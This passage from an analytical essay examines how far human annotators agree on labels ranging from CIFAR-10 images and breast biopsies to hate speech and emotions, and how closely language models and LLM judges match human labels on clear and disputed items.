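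Stipulating a definition can turn label B into something like label A, as a fixed word list does for hate speech. If a company defines merit as three years' experience and a certificate, the ceiling will rise towards 100%, even if no one on the hiring panel has changed her mind about merit. Stipulation is therefore most defensible where having a settled answer matters more to people than which answer it is.

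### People must decide these cases too

A court cannot decline a case because justice is a contested concept, and a platform that leaves every disputed post online has made a decision about each one. Restricting AI to clear-cut categories leaves these cases to people, who may be no better able to decide them.

Critics often object that machines cannot properly explain their decisions. Cox (2026), a legal scholar, replies that this objection does not favour human judges, because judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do and then cannot give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. The discussion in Frazier and Cox (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, starts from Dworkin's Hercules and treats this uncertainty about norms as the problem that the debate over a "right to a human decision" has missed. Cox adds that the uncertainty also undermines part of the case for machines, because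 it is hard to show that a machine reaches the right outcome more often when nobody knows which outcome is right.

The majority-share ceiling also applies to people, because a human official gives one answer per case. An official drawn at random does worse by this measure than a model that follows the majority. For label B, the official would match another annotator on 66% of items and the model would match one on 80%, though the small panel exaggerates the gap. The objection that one person in five will disagree with the model's answers therefore applies more strongly to the official, since about one in three will disagree with the official's answers.

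If 60% of people consider a certain kind of joke hateful and 40% do not, a model that follows the majority removes every such joke, so the 40% lose every time. If moderators drawn from the whole population decide individually, about two jokes in five stay up. Some people will see the moderators' decisions as unequal treatment of identical jokes, and the model's consistency as a clear improvement. Others will reply that the 40% should sometimes prevail on a question that has no correct answer.

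## How far people agree when they label things

Labelling studies broadly show that people agree more about physical categories than social ones, but people disagree widely about some physical categories and hardly at all about some social ones. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa or as Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that uses the same scale and can handle missing labels.

This research largely leaves out the most clear-cut categories, because there is little reason to ask several people to label something that can be measured. A courier with a scale, for example, doesn't need five people to estimate what a parcel weighs. Most studies therefore start with things that people judge by eye.

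### Everyday objects

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs that researchers use to test AI systems. Each shows one of ten things, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 online workers label the 10,000 test images, with about 51 labels per image, and released the results as CIFAR-10H. The workers were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images, according to *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026). Unanimity among 51 people is a strict test, because even if each person slipped at random on only 2% of images, all 51 would agree on only about 36% of them.

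The real disagreements tended to fall on similar animals, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because blurry pictures would produce varied answers. People rarely make mistakes on sharp photographs when the classes do not overlap. The main cause was therefore missing information, and a better photograph would settle most of these cases.

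Carelessness also lowers agreement on clear categories. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), people averaged 93.9% accuracy on the test images. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) examined another set of CIFAR-10 labels, with the same ten classes, in which annotators were right only about 82% of the time.

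ImageNet is a larger collection, with 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to test models, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000. The original labelling procedure probably contributed to these problems. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that annotators saw one proposed label and only had to confirm that it fitted. Someone shown a computer on a desk would say yes to either "desk" or "computer".

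Earlier attempts to correct ImageNet reached different figures. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept the original label where several models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to crowd workers, with five workers per task. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists an estimate that about 20% of the validation labels were wrong. The estimates probably differ partly because it is a judgement call whether a label is wrong when it names a real but minor object in the picture. Volkov and colleagues conclude that nobody could label so many images properly in one pass, because problems with the definitions emerge only during the work.

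### Tissue slides and scans

In the best-known study of agreement among pathologists, Joann Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each diagnose 60 breast biopsies, from a set of 240, and compared the diagnoses with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus on 75% of diagnoses overall. They matched it on 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The three experts had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before discussing them.

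Most of this disagreement concerns borderline cases. Tissue changes gradually from normal to cancerous, and atypia lies in the middle. In a later study of skin biopsies, Elmore's group had pathologists read the same slides twice, at least eight months apart. The pathologists repeated their first diagnosis for about 83% of the most advanced melanomas but only 35% of moderately abnormal moles.

Radiologists also differ widely in how they apply some categories. In a 2016 study by Brian Sprague and colleagues, 83 American radiologists judged whether women had dense breasts, which make tumours harder to see on a mammogram. Individual radiologists rated between 6% and 85% of their patients as having dense breasts, and large differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics. Software can estimate density as a percentage, which would remove much of this variation,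 but someone would still have to decide what percentage counts as dense.

These studies support restricting AI by type of case rather than by whole field. In pathology, agreement on advanced disease is about as high as on blurry photographs of animals, but agreement on the middle grades is poor, and a rule for the whole field would treat both kinds of case the same.

### Clouds and car features

Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, had 22 people sort webcam photographs of Mount Fuji into five classes: perfect, clear, cloudy and obscured views, and unusable frames. Although clouds and mountains are physical things, pairs of annotators who had labelled at least 30 of the same frames had a median kappa of only 0.31.

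One researcher labelled a reference set, and the other annotators matched those labels 49.1% of the time. In August 2025 the same researcher relabelled 232 frames from May and changed 54% of the labels. That figure may exaggerate the inconsistency, because only 161 of the frames received one of the four visibility classes both times. If the other 71 all count as changes, the researcher moved only about a third of the 161 to a different visibility class. When Bible and colleagues grouped perfect with clear as "good", and cloudy with obscured as "poor", 89% of the 161 frames stayed in the same group.

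Annotators disagreed mostly at the borders between categories. When the reference label was "cloudy", other annotators chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. Under the written rules, "cloudy" meant substantial cloud overlap and "obscured" meant that the mountain was mostly or completely hidden, but cloud cover has no natural break between the two, and the borders reflect what a traveller might want to know. Bible and colleagues suggest that annotators could instead estimate visibility from 0 to 100, and researchers could derive the classes afterwards.

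People can also be inconsistent about matters that sound factual. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in descriptions of video clips, then later marked some of the descriptions again. In Italian, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing, but 0.26 for a wrongly described action and 0.19 for a missing name. Anyone could in principle check the last two kinds of error against the video, though the sample was small, with 90 descriptions.

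The car study, *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026), used formal categories. It recruited more than 40 students to match phrases in British car adverts with the list of features available for that exact car. On 108 tasks that more than one student did, only 52.5% of the 118 pairs of answers matched exactly. But in 53 of the 56 mismatched pairs, one student had linked features that the other left out. Some lists contained the same feature under two names, so a student who picked one name disagreed with a student who picked both. The students were not disagreeing about what a feature such as a heated seat is, and clearer instructions about duplicates or a tidier list would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

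### Hate speech, emotion and ableist language

Three public datasets show how people label more disputed material. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) covers hate speech, *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) covers emotions, and *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) covers ableist language about autism, meaning language that devalues autistic people.

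| Study | Annotators | Items and classes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | 253, three per post | 20,148 social media posts: hateful, offensive or normal | Alpha 0.46 |
| Demszky and colleagues | 82, three or five per comment | 58,009 Reddit comments: 27 emotions or neutral | Kappa from 0.10 (grief) to 0.75 (gratitude) |
| Rizvi and colleagues | 9, three per sentence | 2,400 Reddit sentences: ableist or not | Kappa 0.25 |

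Mathew and colleagues had screened their annotators, choosing 253 of 621 trial participants, but on 919 posts the three annotators each chose a different class. The researchers left those posts out of their analysis. A major difficulty seems to be the border between hateful and offensive. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two specialists later reviewed 597 posts where a model's prediction differed from the stored label. They judged 335 of the labels doubtful and found that annotators had drawn this border inconsistently. But their review added only two more opinions, and it did not cover posts where the model's prediction matched the label.

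The alpha of 0.46 reflects the choice of posts as well as the concept of hate speech. Mathew and colleagues searched for posts containing words from lists of abusive terms, some of which people also use harmlessly among friends. A random sample would contain far more posts that nobody finds hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that annotators can agree very closely on datasets made up of clear hate and clear non-hate, even with minimal guidelines.

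*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports an average kappa of about 0.27 for emotions. Annotators probably agree well on gratitude because people tend to say "thank you" when they feel it, while grief is rare and close to sadness. The annotators, all native English speakers from India, saw each comment without its author or the surrounding discussion, so they often had too little information. *EmoS* (2026) also describes some annotators who label remorse as sadness, disappointment and remorse, and others who mark only the dominant emotion. Both kinds may read a comment the same way and still label it differently.

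The dispute over ableist language is more genuine. Rizvi and colleagues examined 100 of the sentences that most divided their annotators and found that 48 used medical terminology or stereotypes about autism. Some people consider "low-functioning" an insult, while others consider it a description. Many of the sentences also lacked context, such as whether the writer was autistic.

Letting autistic people decide such cases does not guarantee one answer. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) reports that two autistic adults independently labelled 100 sentences drawn at random from the same dataset and disagreed on 52 of them, though two people cannot represent a community.

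People agree more closely on some other labels for language. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), two annotators labelled the meanings of words, including slang, with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.92. *SPOT* (2025) covered a more social category, comments that intervene critically in French online conversations. Three people tried out draft rules on ten difficult cases and revised them, and agreement on a sample of 500 then reached an alpha of about 0.80. People can agree closely about the social meaning of a text when the question is narrow enough.

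### Coarser classes

Merging classes is the simplest way to raise agreement. In the Mount Fuji study, annotators matched the reference 49.1% of the time on the exact class, and 90.2% of the time when the classes were merged into two groups, good and poor. Chance explains part of this increase, since a person guessing at random would match about 25% of labels with four equally common classes and 50% with two. Merging also removes the distinction between cloudy and obscured, which had caused most of the disagreement.

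Merging categories improves agreement only when people were confusing those categories with each other. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had three annotators look for arguments that leave a premise unstated. In the first round, agreement (alpha) was 0.100 with three classes but only 0.018 after the researchers merged two of them. By the third round, alpha was slightly higher with the merged classes, at 0.454 against 0.412.

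Researchers can also ask people to label longer passages. The participants in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) generally disagreed about which sentences in a story were ableist, but most agreed that the stories as a whole were. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team decided to label whole exchanges instead of single sentences to raise agreement. They then counted a stereotype once even if a lawyer had repeated it several times, although repetition may be what sways a jury.

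Coarser labels help only people who don't need the finer distinctions, as with the terrain classes on Mars. A platform that merges "hateful" with "offensive" may get more consistent labels, but it can no longer remove one kind of post and keep the other.

### Stricter instructions

The clearest evidence on how instructions affect agreement comes from an experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They distinguish descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a rule someone else wrote. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

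| Instruction | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People labeled the same posts and were randomly assigned their instructions, so the guidelines are the likely cause of the difference. A short definition did not improve agreement. People who received one disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own opinions where the definition left gaps.

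The kappa of 0.78 measures how well 20 people could follow one view of hate speech, whether or not they shared it. A team with the opposite view might have written guidelines that worked equally well. An organisation can therefore turn a contested category into a clear-cut one by writing detailed guidelines, much as it could by using a fixed word list.

Giving annotators written rules has advantages. People outside the organisation can inspect and criticise a written rule, but not the private standards of 20 annotators. A company that moderates posts also needs its moderators to apply the same policy. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook gave to its moderators. But Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes such rules may disregard minority views, and that no guidelines cover every case. They also cite work by Sap and colleagues in which targeted instructions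 reduced but did not eliminate annotators' racial bias.

### Training and discussion

Agreement usually rises as annotators practise and discuss their labels. In the study of unstated premises, alpha rose sharply over the three rounds as the researchers tightened the guidelines. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two English teachers classified learners' mistakes, discussing their disagreements and updating the guidelines between batches. They matched exactly on 63% of items in the first batch and 76% in the third. Each batch also contained new items, so neither study shows how much of the rise came from practice, discussion, better rules or easier material.

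Some of the gain in agreement may come from dropping annotators. The enthymeme researchers dropped one whose work deteriorated towards the end of each set. They attributed this to fatigue rather than a different point of view, which is plausible given the timing, but they acknowledge that error is hard to distinguish from legitimate variation.

Training can also teach annotators a position on the disputed question. Before the ableism study, Rizvi and colleagues gave their annotators an orientation that criticised the medical view of autism, which treats it as a disorder, and presented neurodiversity, which treats it as a valid human difference. Annotators who finished soon after the orientation agreed with each other more. They may have remembered the instructions better, or those who took longer may have drifted back to their own views. Many of the sentences that divided the annotators used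 the medical terminology the orientation had criticised, so learning this task partly meant learning one side's view.

### Who the annotators are

Different groups of people label the same things in systematically different ways. Research summarised by Röttger and colleagues found that annotators who were not Black more often rated African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people more often rated random comments as toxic. A study across eight countries found wide differences over sexually explicit language, but people in all eight judged support for mass murder very harmful. So even a contested category such as harmfulness has cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

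In a small team, one person can change how much the annotators agree. In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the others marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement fell to 39%, and the team discussed the disputed items and revised the guidelines. This may have either corrected the newcomer's misunderstanding of the task or removed a legitimate, broader view of stigma from the data.

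Some researchers look for shared perspectives by grouping annotators who tend to agree. *ARGUS* (2026) did this for labels of whether an online comment tells a story. Kappa was 0.40 overall but 0.50 and 0.61 within two groups, which the researchers took as evidence of stable differences in perspective. This reasoning is partly circular, because grouping people by how often they agree produces more agreement within the groups, even if some of it was luck. A better test would form the groups on one set of comments and measure agreement on another.

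Developers must then decide how much each view counts. One version of the ableism labels gives extra weight to annotators who are autistic or have accepting attitudes towards autism. AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages that Belay and colleagues use, labels two-to-two ties as "hate" in several languages. Both are defensible policy choices, but someone who sees only the final labels cannot tell that anyone made them.

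### Using agreement to draw the line

Kappa figures from different tasks do not form a single scale, which is a problem for a regulator hoping to implement the proposal by setting a minimum kappa. In the ableism study, annotators used the "ableist" label for about 14% of their judgments, so the kappa of 0.25 implies that two annotators agreed about 82% of the time. Annotators of Mount Fuji agreed on only 47% of exact labels, yet their kappa was slightly higher. The car study had a kappa of 0.64 with 52.5% exact matches. Kappa cannot exceed the raw agreement it is calculated from, so the 0.64 must have been calculated from a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial matches.

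Agreement also doesn't establish that labels are valid. Annotators confirmed the original ImageNet labels, but many were wrong. Pathologists matched the consensus of three experts on 96% of invasive cancers, which is strong evidence of cancer but doesn't show what happened to the patients. The gap between agreement and validity may be wider for emotions. Harvey and colleagues describe research on teams that had people label momentary feelings in videos of faces, then judged the labels by whether a model could predict something broader, such as whether the person was generally sad.

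A rule requiring a kappa of at least 0.7 would allow AI to judge hate speech under the detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues wrote, but not to sort photographs of clouds into four classes. A company that failed the test could easily pass it with the same product by merging two classes, leaving out the posts people disagreed on, or replacing an annotator who kept disagreeing with the others. To prevent this, a regulator would need to see the guidelines and the discarded items, and to collect labels from people the company had not chosen.

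## How well models do on clear and on disputed labels

On many labelling tasks, recent language models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and they differ from people mostly on items that people also disagree about. This is good evidence that ambiguous labels limit how well any model can score, but weaker evidence that models judge disputed items badly, because the usual tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's performance on those items.

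### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They chose 14 published studies of political texts and took one yes/no label from each, such as whether a passage concerns fiscal policy or whether a speech uses moral rhetoric. They drew 100 texts at random from each study and wrote instructions based on the published descriptions. Each of them then labelled every text independently, and 13 language models labelled the same texts from the same instructions. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

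To separate clear texts from unclear ones, they set one person's labels aside and checked whether the other two people agreed. They then measured how often each model matched the third person, and repeated this, setting aside each person in turn. The table shows the results for the seven tasks on which people agreed more and the seven on which they agreed less. The percentages for people follow from Nakamura and colleagues' published agreement rates.

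| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and models (all but Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Other two people agree: models match the third person | 89% | 81% |
| Other two people agree: they match the third person | 92% | 81% |
| Other two people disagree: models match the third person | 66% | 65% |
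| Other two people disagree: they match the third person | 50% | 50% |

Only Mistral 7B did clearly worse than people. The 165 crowd workers who labelled some of the same texts agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. This matters because crowd workers supply many of the labels that developers use.

Part of the fall from 89% to 66% on hard texts follows from the study's design. With only two possible labels, when two people disagree, exactly one of them must match the third person. The two therefore average 50% however careful they are, so the models' 66% is better than the human figure for the same texts.

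The person set aside is also always in the majority on these texts, because one of the other two gave the same label. The 66% is therefore how often models gave the majority label when three people split two to one. Suppose 66% of a large population would choose "yes" for such a text. The chance that exactly two people on a panel of three choose "yes" is 3 × 0.66² × 0.34, and the chance that exactly two choose "no" is 3 × 0.66 × 0.34². The ratio between these is 66 to 34, so a model that always gave the more popular label would match the majority of a split panel 66% of the time, and no model could do better. Nobody knows how a larger population would have split on the real texts, so the models may have had room to improve or none at all.

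### Changing the model or the prompt

Comparing the models with each other avoids this problem, because the human labels then only sort the texts into two groups. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, two answers drawn at random from the 13 models differed 7.5% of the time on texts where all three people agreed and 25% of the time on texts where they split. The figures for the other seven tasks were 8.5% and 23.9%. An organisation that switches to another model would therefore change a much larger share of its decisions on disputed texts than on clear ones.

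The wording of the prompt also matters more on disputed texts. Nakamura and colleagues gave seven freely downloadable models 64 versions of the instructions, made by including or leaving out each of six components, such as the definition of the topic or the request to reason step by step. In the tasks with higher human agreement, two randomly chosen versions gave different labels for GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller models, about 4% of the time on unanimous texts and 17% on split ones. Five other models showed the same pattern, but Mistral 7B's labels changed often on both kinds of text.

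Rerunning the same prompt gave more mixed results. Over ten runs with the usual randomness switched on, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 11% of the unanimous texts and 41% of the split ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B did so on only 0.9% and 2.0%. A model can thus give the same answer every time to a question that divides people, so its consistency doesn't show that the question is clear. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that when other models scored the quality of machine-written text, their scores were inconsistent from run to run and, in the worst case, almost arbitrary.

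Specialists also disagree more about the texts on which models disagree. For two of the tasks, climate security and fiscal policy, Nakamura and colleagues picked the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, and asked five political scientists who work on those subjects to label them. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second. The sample is small, but it suggests that expertise does not remove the difficulty.

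### How much of this was about contested categories

Vague instructions probably caused much of the disagreement in these tasks. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of the hardest tasks, about an adversary's domestic politics, to add clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with those people. The people were labelling the same texts for a second time, so practice may explain part of their improvement, but it can't explain the models' improvement because the models had no memory of the first round. Mistral 7B and another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

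The study is therefore better evidence about label ambiguity in general than about contested categories. Few people have strong feelings about what counts as fiscal policy, and a researcher who needs a definition can choose one. As with the hate speech guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested, agreement in applying a rule doesn't show that anyone endorses it.

The study also shows that a rule covering whole tasks would misjudge many of the texts within them. If a regulator allowed AI for the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 and barred it from the other seven, the rule would allow 135 texts on which the three people disagreed and exclude 440 on which they were unanimous. Some of that unanimity was due to chance. For emotive rhetoric, agreement was no better than chance, yet all three people gave the same label to about 30 of the 100 texts. Even so, nearly every task included unclear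 cases.

### Rituals and TED talks

Models can do badly on a label even when people agree about it. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Two people had labelled every description for six features, such as whether participants sang or marched in time with each other. Models generally did better on the features that the two people agreed about more. The correlation between kappa, which measures agreement between the two people, and the models' F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, though six features are too few to make that figure precise.

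People agreed almost perfectly on synchronised singing (kappa 0.92), but the models averaged an F1 of only 0.57, and the best reached 0.75. On dancing, the best model's F1 was 0.79, equal to the human kappa. Goodall and colleagues treat this as parity, but equal values do not mean equal performance because kappa and F1 are different measures.

They also tested 115 other features, nearly all of which a single expert had labelled, and the best overall F1 was 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on features that the texts tend to state outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral, but below 0.30 on those a reader has to infer, such as whether participants were in psychological discomfort. With only one expert's labels, it is impossible to tell how much of the lower score comes from the models' errors and how much from the expert's own reading. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and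 several were small.

A model can also outperform human annotators on a label that they find hard. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied how speakers in TED talks express opinions. The annotators, 24 linguistics students with a semester's training, had to say whether a sentence expressed a feeling, judged someone's conduct or evaluated a thing. One annotator took the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as evaluating a thing, and another took it as judging conduct. A senior researcher labelled 440 sentences as the standard.

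| Alpha with the senior researcher | Feelings | Conduct | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Three language models | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the students' figures also include their disagreements with each other. None of the students was a native speaker of English. The standard was one senior researcher's opinion, and another might have chosen different labels, so the result shows that the models came closer to that person's judgement than the students did. Imamovic and colleagues consider neither the students' labels nor the models' reliable enough to train a classifier on.

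### When models agree with each other

Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers refine them in similar ways, so several models may give a text the same label because they share a bias. A developer who takes their agreement as confirmation could therefore accept labels that are consistent but wrong.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this concern in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. They collected nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election and had six models label them for five kinds of harmful content. Crowd workers labelled 1,000 of the posts using the same definitions. The table gives kappa for four of the five categories.

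| Category | Between two people | Between two models | Between a majority of models and a majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

People and models found the same categories easy and hard. But the models agreed with each other much more than people did, and more than they agreed with people.

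Careless crowd workers could produce some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. If every post has a true "speculation" label, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and each person and model makes independent mistakes, then a kappa of 0.21 between two people implies that each is right about 73% of the time. A kappa of 0.58 between two models implies that each is right about 88% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three people would be right about 82% of the time and a majority of three models about 96%, so the two majorities should agree with a kappa of about 0.59. The actual kappa was 0.31, so either the models share mistakes, or the people do, or the two groups understand "speculation" differently.

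The labels are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and the human majority was hardly a neutral standard. Of the 34 crowd workers, 14 were Democrats and 3 were Republicans. More conservative workers labelled posts as hate speech more often and as speculation slightly less often, so a group with different politics would have produced somewhat different majority labels.

Other studies give less reason for concern. In the ritual study, the average kappa was only 0.23 between models, compared with 0.57 between people, so the models hardly shared a single view. This was partly because the smallest model reported nearly every feature as present. The political science study allows a more direct test because it compared models with specialists. A shared bias would be hardest to notice on texts where the models agree. On the ten such texts in each task, models matched the specialists 89.5%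 of the time, while the specialists matched each other 93.3% of the time. That leaves room for only a small shared error, but the comparison covers just 20 texts, on fiscal policy and climate security. It would not have revealed a shared bias about which insults are acceptable, and a platform would not find that bias by checking one model's hate speech labels against another's.

### Scores that flatter the models

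Researchers often use a language model, called a judge, to rate other systems' work. They usually test the judge against a pooled label, which is the median or mean of several people's ratings. If three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 5 out of 5, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the median exactly, even though one person thinks the summary is poor and another thinks it is excellent. Gordon and colleagues described a similar problem with majority labels in 2021, before judges of this kind were common.

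He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much pooling people's ratings into one label makes judges in software engineering look better. One of their datasets contains 400 notes in which programmers describe changes to their code. Six people had rated how well each note explained the reason for the change, and on half of the notes their ratings differed by two points or more on a five-point scale. On those notes, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, while the people had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. This comparison favored GPT-4, because the people were compared with other individuals, whose ratings vary more than a median does. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

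Selecting disputed items can also make a model misleadingly appear to outperform people. In a second dataset, a panel of three people had rated how fully short summaries described pieces of code. On summaries that received three different ratings, the panel's alpha was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. But selecting items because three people disagreed about them ensures that those three will agree poorly. To test this effect, He and colleagues put a person in the model's place and used the other two people to select the disputed summaries. The person seemed to beat the panel by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

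In a fair comparison over all items, the best model judges from the original studies scored below people on all nine measures, and the difference was clear on eight. They also did worse than people on many items that people had rated unanimously. Selection partly explains this too, since people match each other perfectly on items chosen for their unanimity. But when five people chose the clear notes and a sixth person was compared with GPT-4 on them, the sixth person still did better. Models can therefore get an item wrong even when people agree on it, although a quality rating that several people happen to share is not the same as a clear-cut category.

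Tests can also mislead by forcing people to choose one answer when they consider more than one defensible. Suppose that 30 people in 100 think a comment is toxic, 30 think it is not, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If all 40 answer "not toxic" when forced to choose, 30% of the answers will be "toxic". If all 40 answer "toxic", 70% will be. A model that reproduced the 100 views exactly, but converted the 40 "either" views to the opposite answer from the one people chose, would appear badly wrong.

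Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proved that when raters must pick one option, their answers alone cannot reveal their underlying opinions, even if nobody makes a mistake. They then examined a public set of comments rated for toxicity, which does not record how many of the people who did not choose "toxic" would have accepted it as reasonable. Which model matched people's decisions more often depended on that missing share. If none of them would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. The figures change so much because many more comments then pass the 50% mark at which the test counts them as toxic.

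An easy remedy is to let raters say that both answers are reasonable, which makes their opinions visible. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced ratings. Nakamura and colleagues suggest a similar approach to reporting results. If 20 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 30 of the other 80 are positive, a researcher can report that between 30% and 50% of the texts are positive. This range helps with totals but not with decisions about single texts.

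Even a fair test of agreement has limited value if the human labels are poor measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines three papers that tested judges on the same collection of summaries, which people had rated for fluency and other qualities. All three were supposedly measuring the same thing, but one gave the judge no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the third added irrelevant material to the original definition. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models often apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. This is a serious fault for a contested category, because a platform may adopt one definition of hate speech and its model may enforce another.

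### Whether newer models do better

He and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all from 2026. Each came closer to the pooled labels than the older judges on at most four of the nine measures. For example, Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-4, a model from 2023, at rating how well a note described a change (0.54 against 0.41) but worse at rating how well it gave the reason (0.60 against 0.75). People scored 0.65 and 0.78 on these two measures.

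This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models. The original researchers tried several models and prompts and kept the best combination, and He and colleagues reused those prompts unchanged. Prompts written for the newer models might have raised their scores. Still, the result suggests that models don't automatically agree more with people about quality as they become more capable in general.

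Newer and larger models had an advantage when the instructions were complicated. In an additional test, Nakamura and colleagues used a detailed scheme with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, whereas the three researchers averaged 0.46. On the 14 simpler tasks, recent medium-sized and large models performed about equally well. They had already reached the level of human agreement, so further progress would barely show. Stronger models released since these tests might do better on long instructions or inferences from long texts.

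Models may be improving more slowly in consistency than in accuracy. *AI's Reliability Gap* summarises work by Rabanser and colleagues (2026) on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They found that reliability lagged well behind accuracy and on some measures did not improve in more advanced models. For instance, minor changes in data formatting could still disrupt an agent's work. These were not labelling tasks, but an organisation that labels millions of items would face the same kind of problem.

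In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program, so developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer and train it on enormous numbers of them. If the gap is real, it favours the proposal, because answers can be checked this way only when the categories are clear-cut.

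The labelling studies only partly fit this picture. Models agreed with people on questions such as whether a speech uses moral rhetoric, which nobody can verify, about as well as people agreed with each other. They fell well short of human agreement on singing in rituals, where people hardly ever disagreed. An experiment by some of the same researchers also counts against a sharp divide. *Open world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 co-authors, argues that standard benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate AI because they include only precisely specified tasks that a computer can check. In the team's first test without those limits, an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store for about $25. The task was long and loosely specified, though Apple's acceptance of the app was a clear sign of success.

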